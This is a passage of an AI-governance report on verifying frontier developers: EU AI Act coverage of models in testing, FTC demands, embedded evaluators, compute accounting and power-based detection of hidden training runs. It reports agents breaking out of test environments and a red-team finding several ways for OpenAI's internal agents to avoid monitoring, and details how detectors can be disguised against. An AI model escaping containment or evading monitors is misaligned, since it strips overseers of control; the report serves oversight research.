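The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model without a formal investigation, but it must open one before it can impose a fine.

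### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test environment as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remarks and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

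The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, and an agent inside Hugging Face's servers is operating in those conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not meet that definition. The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. That position is easiest to defend if the provider later releases the model. If it never does, a court would have to decide whether the duties ever began.

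A related dispute concerns models that a company finishes but uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers them because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. On this reading, the Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo calls the question open. An American company could also argue that a model used only by its staff in California is not in use in the EU.

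A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission can demand evidence about a model only once it is on the market, so it cannot use this power to check a model that is still secret.

### The American subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands (a kind of subpoena) to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14 for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

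The FTC relies on its general power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't have to show that a model crossed a compute threshold or was on the market. If a company has told the public that it tests every model before its staff use it, the FTC can compare that statement with internal documents and with what executives say under questioning. It has less to check if the company has made no public promises.

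So far, nearly everything the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies' own disclosures. The Commission and the FTC have used their legal powers to demand more information, but neither has published what it learned, and confidentiality rules may keep much of it secret. Their requests also followed the disclosures, so they don't show whether a regulator can find an incident that a company kept quiet. The Commission's scientific advisers have warned that many incidents may go unreported, and OpenAI's missing report on RubyGems is an example.

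### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

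OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Bank examiners work for the government, which decides whom to send and what they look at. Here the companies chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them, and a company that disliked the results could presumably decline to renew the agreement. Payment could also create pressure. METR has said it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

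An earlier project suggests that such assessors can find and publish unwelcome facts. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. An outsider could hardly have learned of the original gap from a published model. But OpenAI had invited the researchers to look for faults in its monitoring system, and a company with a secret to protect could have directed them elsewhere.

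### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

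Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to see whether the auditors had reported them honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. If every violation the auditors reported was real, then about 56% of the factories with a clean report (52 of every 93) were violators. A clean report should therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

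Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. If false clean reports for particulates fell by that much and pollution had stayed the same, a clean report would have lowered the chance of a violation to about 20%. In fact, factories under the new system also cut their emissions, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

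Companies choose their AI assessors, just as they chose the old auditors. But Gujarat's auditors competed for routine business and sent their reports to the regulator, while METR publishes its findings under its own name and depends on its reputation with the public and with researchers. It would be unreasonable to assume that AI assessors are as dishonest as Gujarat's auditors were, and METR's report on OpenAI is evidence against that assumption. Pressure to please the companies may instead affect which questions an assessor agrees to leave alone, or how gently it words a conclusion. This would be harder to detect than a false reading, because AI safety tests seldom have a legal limit that a model must stay below.

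Regulators could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the way assessors are paid. The Commission already appoints its own experts under Article 92, and New York could use its fees to pay assessors if legislators restored the audits they dropped. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with an AI provider over at least the previous year. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the organisations that know these companies best may be the hardest to appoint. With so few candidates, random assignment would also do little to stop a company from guessing its next assessor.

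Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat would only partly work for AI development. If the developer has kept the same version of the model, the prompts and the settings, a second team can rerun a safety test and check whether the first team reported the result honestly. But the technicians in Gujarat knew where each chimney was, whereas nobody can repeat a measurement on a training run that the developer never declared. An assessor who truthfully reports having seen no such run may not have had access to the chips it ran on.

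## Compute accounting: do the declared training runs explain the chips?

If a developer leaves a training run out of its declaration, compute accounting may still reveal that its chips did more work than it declared. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium.

AI regulators have not yet adopted the method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

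### The balance in four steps

The verifier first counts the chips, using purchase records and rental contracts. Suppose a developer had 20,000 chips for 90 days.

The verifier then counts chip-hours. With 20,000 chips over 90 days, the developer could have used at most 20,000 × 90 × 24, or 43.2 million. For rented chips, the verifier can use the cloud companies' billing records, which Ansari rates as usable now, but each company's records cover only its own machines. For chips the developer owns, Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

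The third step is to convert the declared training runs into chip-hours. The rule used earlier estimates the number of operations in a run as 6 × N × D, where N counts only the active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter (the backward pass), which takes about four more, for a total of about six.

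The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token, N is 50 billion. A verifier that used the full trillion would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 20, and the developer could use the excess to hide a large second run.

Baker and colleagues give the formula for the conversion:

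chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the developer declares one model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second could do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ at 40% utilisation. The declared run therefore accounts for 12.5 million chip-hours.

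Finally, the verifier examines the remainder, which in this case is 30.7 million chip-hours, or 71% of the total. At the same utilisation, those hours could have supplied 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a second run more than twice as large as the declared one.

### An inefficient developer can look guilty

The result depends heavily on utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can vary from below 1% to around 90%. Developers commonly reach about 50% in training.

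| Utilisation | Chip-hours the declared run explains | Chip-hours left over | Compute the rest could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0 million | 18.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 12.5 million | 30.7 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 10.0 million | 33.2 million | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Suppose the developer is honest but its software is poor, so the run reached only 20% utilization and took 25 million chip-hours. A verifier that assumes 40% will accept only half of those chip-hours, and the other 12.5 million will look like enough to train a second model as large as the first. If the verifier instead assumes 20% and the developer secretly reached 40%, the developer has 12.5 million chip-hours to spare for a hidden run.

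Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation, which makes it harder to hide a run but more likely that an honest developer is falsely accused. To limit this risk, they suggest using the highest utilisation that developers have achieved in practice on similar work, and giving inefficient developers technical help. A national regulator might struggle to give that help without passing one company's trade secrets to another. It could more easily ask for the training logs, which normally record how many tokens the run processed each second.

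A chip's peak speed is also higher when it works on less precise numbers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit but declared 16-bit, the run would appear to account for 12.5 million chip-hours but would have used only 6.25 million. The developer could train a second model of the same size with the chip-hours it saved.

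Developers also sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A verifier that counts chip-hours will see this as lower utilisation. One that estimates operations from power use, which Baker and colleagues also consider, would get 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for a declared run of 1.8 × 10²⁵, and would suspect a hidden run unless it allowed for the repeats.

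A developer with several kinds of chip can also cheat by misreporting which chips did which job. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. In a given time, the first can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer shows the verifier 100 units of each job and says each server did the job it is slow at, when in fact each did the other job and finished in half the time. The verifier can prevent this by giving credit only for an efficient division of the work.

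### Inference, experiments and post-training

An honest developer can have a large remainder. If the developer in the example split its compute evenly between inference and research, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI roughly did in 2025, inference would take 21.6 million chip-hours. The declared run would take 12.5 million of the research half, leaving 9.1 million for experiments, failed runs and post-training, with no hidden run. The verifier therefore needs declarations for these activities too.

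Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. At 10% utilisation, 21.6 million chip-hours would let the declared model process about 19 trillion tokens. The verifier can compare that figure with customers' bills, but free users and the developer's own staff aren't billed. The developer may also have good reason to keep utilisation low, since less busy chips can answer customers faster. This makes it easier to hide a training run by overstating the chip-hours used for inference. If the developer claims 10% utilisation but achieves 20%, it frees 10.8 million chip-hours, which could supply 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at 40% utilisation, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

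Experiments and failed runs may leave no product that a verifier can examine. Some failures are certain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, the developer in the example would have about 860 failures in 90 days. A dishonest developer could pass off a successful hidden run as a failed one, so the regulator should require developers to keep the logs and last saved weights of any large abandoned run. Small jobs also need some attention, because a developer can divide a long run into short jobs that each start from the weights the previous one saved.

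Developers have also been putting more compute into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and then trains on them. The 6ND rule counts only the training. Suppose the declared model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers and then trains on all of them. Generating them takes 4 × 10²³ operations, and training on them takes three times as many, 1.2 × 10²⁴. But if generation runs at 10% utilisation and training at 40%, generation takes 1.1 million chip-hours and training only 0.8 million. A verifier that applied the 6ND rule alone would miss more than half of these chip-hours, so the developer has to declare how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on.

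Even with full declarations, some chip-hours will remain unexplained. If the developer in the example can explain 95% of its chip-hours, the other 5% could supply at most about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. But for a developer with 1 million chips, around the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, a 5% gap could supply 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above even California's threshold of 10²⁶. The method therefore works best on developers of moderate size. For the largest ones, a regulator would need much more precise accounts or other kinds of evidence.

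### Finding chips that nobody declared

The balance covers only chips the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier can start with the manufacturers' sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from Nvidia's revenue, which included $102.3 billion from computing products for data centres in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides this revenue among types of chip, using estimated prices and what Nvidia tells investors, to estimate roughly how many chips exist. To find out who has them, a regulator would need Nvidia's customer records and then those of the companies that resell its chips.

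A chip registry would keep these records up to date by requiring owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. It could start with a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It could also start with only new chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's stock of compute grows at that rate, chips sold after the registry opened would make up about 84% of it within two years. The other 16% would be unregistered, and would equal the world's entire stock on the day the registry opened.

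A government can lose track of many chips even when it is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 33 times the number of chips in the example.

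Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting that figure down for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and up for undetected smuggling, gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent because they share some cases. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It used about 25%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

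Customs records offer another check because the importing and exporting countries both record the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with smuggling, though the gap does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips in six months of government records and warned that its count almost certainly understates the total. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

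The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is an example of compute accounting. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections of its data centres found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Megaspeed seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

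Huang also told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was involved, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. The missing chips and the closed boxes justify a search, but they don't show where the chips went. Nvidia has since introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

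### Satellite images, permits and power

A large data centre is hard to hide. According to Parshall, satellites can readily detect one that draws about 10 megawatts (MW) or more, which is enough to run and cool about 6,000 H100s. The example's 20,000 chips would draw about 32 MW if they were H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 Epoch was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A regulator with the power to demand documents, which Epoch lacked, should be able to do better.

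Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn. Satellite images showed one building with a complete structure and some cooling fans moving, so Epoch AI judged that it was in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on the cooling equipment, company statements and what Epoch AI knows about Huawei's chips.

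The second figure depends on which chips are inside. Parshall lists Nvidia H100 servers at about 1.28 kilowatts (kW) per chip, so 170 MW could power about 133,000 of them. With a newer, more efficient Nvidia server model, the same power could support the equivalent of more than 250,000 H100s. A verifier therefore cannot determine how much compute a building holds from a satellite image without also knowing the type of chip, and cannot tell from the image which customers rent the chips.

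Building permits and company statements can help with these questions, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on them alone. Smaller sites may escape notice altogether. Unemployment Labs' highest estimate for any of the six Chinese models it assessed was 3,000 Blackwell chips. In air-cooled servers, that many chips would draw about 7 MW by Parshall's figures, which is less than satellites can readily detect.

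### Runs split among cloud companies

A developer that rents its chips can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a workload large enough to report. Researchers call this "structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers structuring fairly easy to detect when one company hosts all the parts, but much harder when the parts are spread among companies that do not share data.

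*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect developers who split a training run into smaller jobs to stay below a legal threshold. Cloud companies would report large jobs to a central body, much as banks report interest payments to tax authorities. A job would count as large if it exceeded a limit on its total operations, operations per second or the speed of the links between its servers. The limit on total operations would be far below the legal threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶. The central body would then add up each customer's reported jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.

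This makes it less useful to split a run into smaller jobs. To perform 10²⁶ operations within three years, a run must average about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A developer that keeps each job slower than that must either wait more than three years, by which time its model would be out of date, or run several jobs at once and pass data between them. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job doesn't help, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs.

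That argument is right, but it means flagging many customers who have done nothing wrong. A company that runs a popular chatbot will exceed some of the same limits. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers rent on such a scale, and they would rather inspect too often than miss a run. To avoid inspecting every flagged customer, cloud companies would have to distinguish training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence against splitting fails if customers can disguise one as the other.

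The proposal also adds up jobs by customer, so a developer could defeat it by renting through several shell companies. To prevent this, cloud companies would need to check who really owns their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that cloud companies share information about customers and that a government team make its own spot checks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate.

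### Runs spread over many small sites

A developer could hide a training run from both cloud companies and satellites by using its own chips and putting a few in each of many buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training across many sites distributed if one organisation controls them all, and decentralised if volunteers pool their chips with nobody in charge. A developer trying to hide a run would probably choose distributed training.

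In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

Rahman simulated a developer that uses this method to evade a proposed treaty under which owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 34 sites below that limit, connected at 100 megabits a second, and $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. These estimates are uncertain because the largest real run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶.

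Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The simulation supports this less strongly than it supports the claim that developers could cross legal thresholds. Small sites have little memory, so they must train a small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. That is less than a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

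On the other hand, the estimated price may be too high. Rahman points out that a fast internet connection costs very little compared with the chips at each site. Using a modified version of the same simulator with connections ten times faster, Parshall found that 124 to 298 sites would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. At the roughly $800,000 a site that Rahman's figures imply, the hardware would cost between $100 million and $240 million.

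Parshall then asks whether inspectors could find these sites from their electricity use. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, fewer than 1% had a load as steady as an AI cluster's. A site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The electricity company, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Such searches can intrude on innocent people. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who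 used a lot of power, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued.

A careful developer would put its chips on the electricity meter of a much larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips. If inspectors visit a random share f of these sites and the developer has chips hidden at m of them, the chance of missing every one is about (1 − f)ᵐ. With 131 hidden sites, visiting 2.3% of the 235,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes about 2,650 visits a year for two years, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year.

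Deterrence may take far fewer visits. A chance of detection just above 25% was enough to deter the provider with the $50 billion turnover. By the same formula, inspectors could reach that with about 260 visits a year. But Parshall assumes that every visit to a hidden site succeeds and that the developer takes its power from the grid. The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

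A run spread over more sites can be just as easy to find. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a scheme in which chips occasionally save records of what they are doing and a verifier examines a random sample of chips. Spreading a run over twice as many chips halves the number of records on each but doubles the chance that the verifier picks a chip that took part. The paper proves that the developer cannot lower its risk of discovery this way. More sites also mean more technicians, electricians and landlords who might reveal the run.

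For now, a developer has little reason to go to so much trouble, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires owners to register their clusters. Putting a few thousand chips in one ordinary building would be cheaper and would produce a better model.

### When better methods overtake the threshold

Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today might take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Distillation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can let a developer do even more with little compute.

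Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold, because as developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but the office would miss efficient ones that may be just as dangerous.

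More efficient methods also make hidden runs harder to find. In the earlier balance, a 5% gap could supply 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of threefold annual improvement, that much compute could train a model as good as one that takes about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only about 10²⁵, which Parshall estimates a developer could supply from 13 to 15 small sites instead of 124 to 298. To keep a 95% chance of finding one of them, inspectors would need to make 21,000 to 24,000 visits a year.

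## Measuring from outside whether chips are training a model

A developer can make its compute accounts balance by logging a hidden training run as inference. To catch this, a verifier needs a way to tell training from inference that doesn't depend on the developer's logs. Several studies from 2026 tried to distinguish the two by measuring the chips' power use over time.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

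Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, and a weight update, whereas inference needs only the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy per token. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't train the model without it.

A chip running inference can use as much power as one training a model, so high power use alone doesn't reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training workloads on one type of chip, and in 35% of them the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was in the same range as in training. Detectors therefore look for patterns over time, such as a brief dip in power during each update of the weights, when the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

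Large runs also draw power in a regular cycle. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, wait for the slowest one, exchange results and start again. They also pause together while they save copies of the weights, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). *EasyRider* (2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large runs on H100 chips, in which the power swings repeated from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

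Such cycles can be visible from the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, that showed power swinging about once every 2.5 seconds. The swings came from data centres' workloads, though observers first mistook them for a grid stability problem.

### Measuring at the chip

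Nvidia's chips report their own power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The runs included training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining. A program that sorts recordings into categories, called a classifier, correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second recordings. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training recordings as training.

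Over the next five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, they used their knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguises. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of the training disguised in this way before it was trained on examples, and all of it afterwards. A verifier can't count on having examples, though, because a developer with a lot to gain may invent a new disguise.

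The bigger weakness is that software on the machine reads these signals and passes them on. A developer that controls the machine could send the verifier readings from a permitted job instead, so the results are reliable only if the chip can sign its readings in a way the developer can't fake. This matters less when the developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because the cloud company controls the machines and can take the readings itself. Cloud companies may therefore be able to use this method sooner than a regulator could install meters, though they would be reporting on some of their largest customers.

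A verifier can attach a probe instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

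The researchers also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. To see how the classifier would handle a new disguise, they tested it on each one after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them, but only 48% to 88% for the one that mixed brief updates with long stretches of inference. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no extra false alarms on their own recordings, so it would probably cause some on new ones.

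A classifier may also fail when a verifier takes it to a new site. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every recording of the chip processing users' prompts, an ordinary part of inference. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one of the three shared runs. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings than Gargiulo and Kulp, but a verifier would meet differences like these in practice.

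Kimpson proposes recording the chip while it does permitted work, then flagging any later activity that looks different. This method needs no examples of disguised training. In a one-day test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the developer secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the first recordings, the monitor will treat training as normal and not flag it. The verifier therefore has to control those recordings, and should also run known training to check that the monitor flags it. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip and did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. A data centre that serves many models would need recordings of every kind of permitted work.

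Someone has to open the servers to fit these probes, although not every chip needs one. If a hidden training run used 10% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in the run. The developer might see which chips had probes and use others, so the verifier would need to move the probes without warning.

### Measuring the whole building

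A meter on a data centre's power supply can stay outside the servers. It measures only total power, which hides the details of what each chip is doing, but the cycle the chips share should still be visible. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. They used a model of training power that Ko and Zhu developed to study the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

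The cycle is hard to find because its speed drifts, for instance when a chip overheats or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly the power swings at each frequency. Their detector looks for a strong swing whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the five-minute windows in which the data centre was mainly doing inference. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady cycle, but only 23% when the cycle drifted moderately. The detector needs only two power readings a second.

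The detector may do worse in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power and have not checked it against measurements. The detector also searches only for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss the slower ones measured on H100 chips. A verifier could search for slower cycles, but would have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

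A battery or other energy store between the chips and the meter could hide the cycle altogether, and an honest developer may have good reason to install one. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another American utility, limits rapid power swings at large sites to 10 MW over the range that includes most training cycles. The example run in *EasyRider* swings by 28 MW, which would probably break that limit. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for server racks that turns these sudden swings into gradual changes over tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the energy store and the chips. With equipment like *EasyRider*'s, the meter would have to go inside the racks, which would lose much of the advantage of measuring from outside.

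If a developer splits a training run among several data centres, a regulator may be able to detect it because the sites' power use rises and falls together. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use power readings that grid operators already collect every second to calculate how much of the variation at several substations follows a single pattern. The share is about a third for three unrelated sites and approaches 100% as the sites move together. They tested the method only on a simulated grid. It would probably miss a run that used DiLoCo, because the sites would exchange updates too rarely to need to work in step.

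| | Chip's own readings | Probe on the power cable | Meter on the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Tested on | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One chip | Simulated data |
| Overall result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 43% in the worst case | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |
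| What the verifier must rely on | The developer has not falsified the readings | Inspectors can reach the chips and protect the probes | Real data centres resemble the simulation, and nothing smooths the power first |

A verifier could use an outside meter to check the chips' own readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer, with a smart plug as the meter. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, which raised the power use measured at the plug but did not appear in the chip's readings. A developer that sent false readings would have to make them consistent with the meter's.

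### Three false alarms a day

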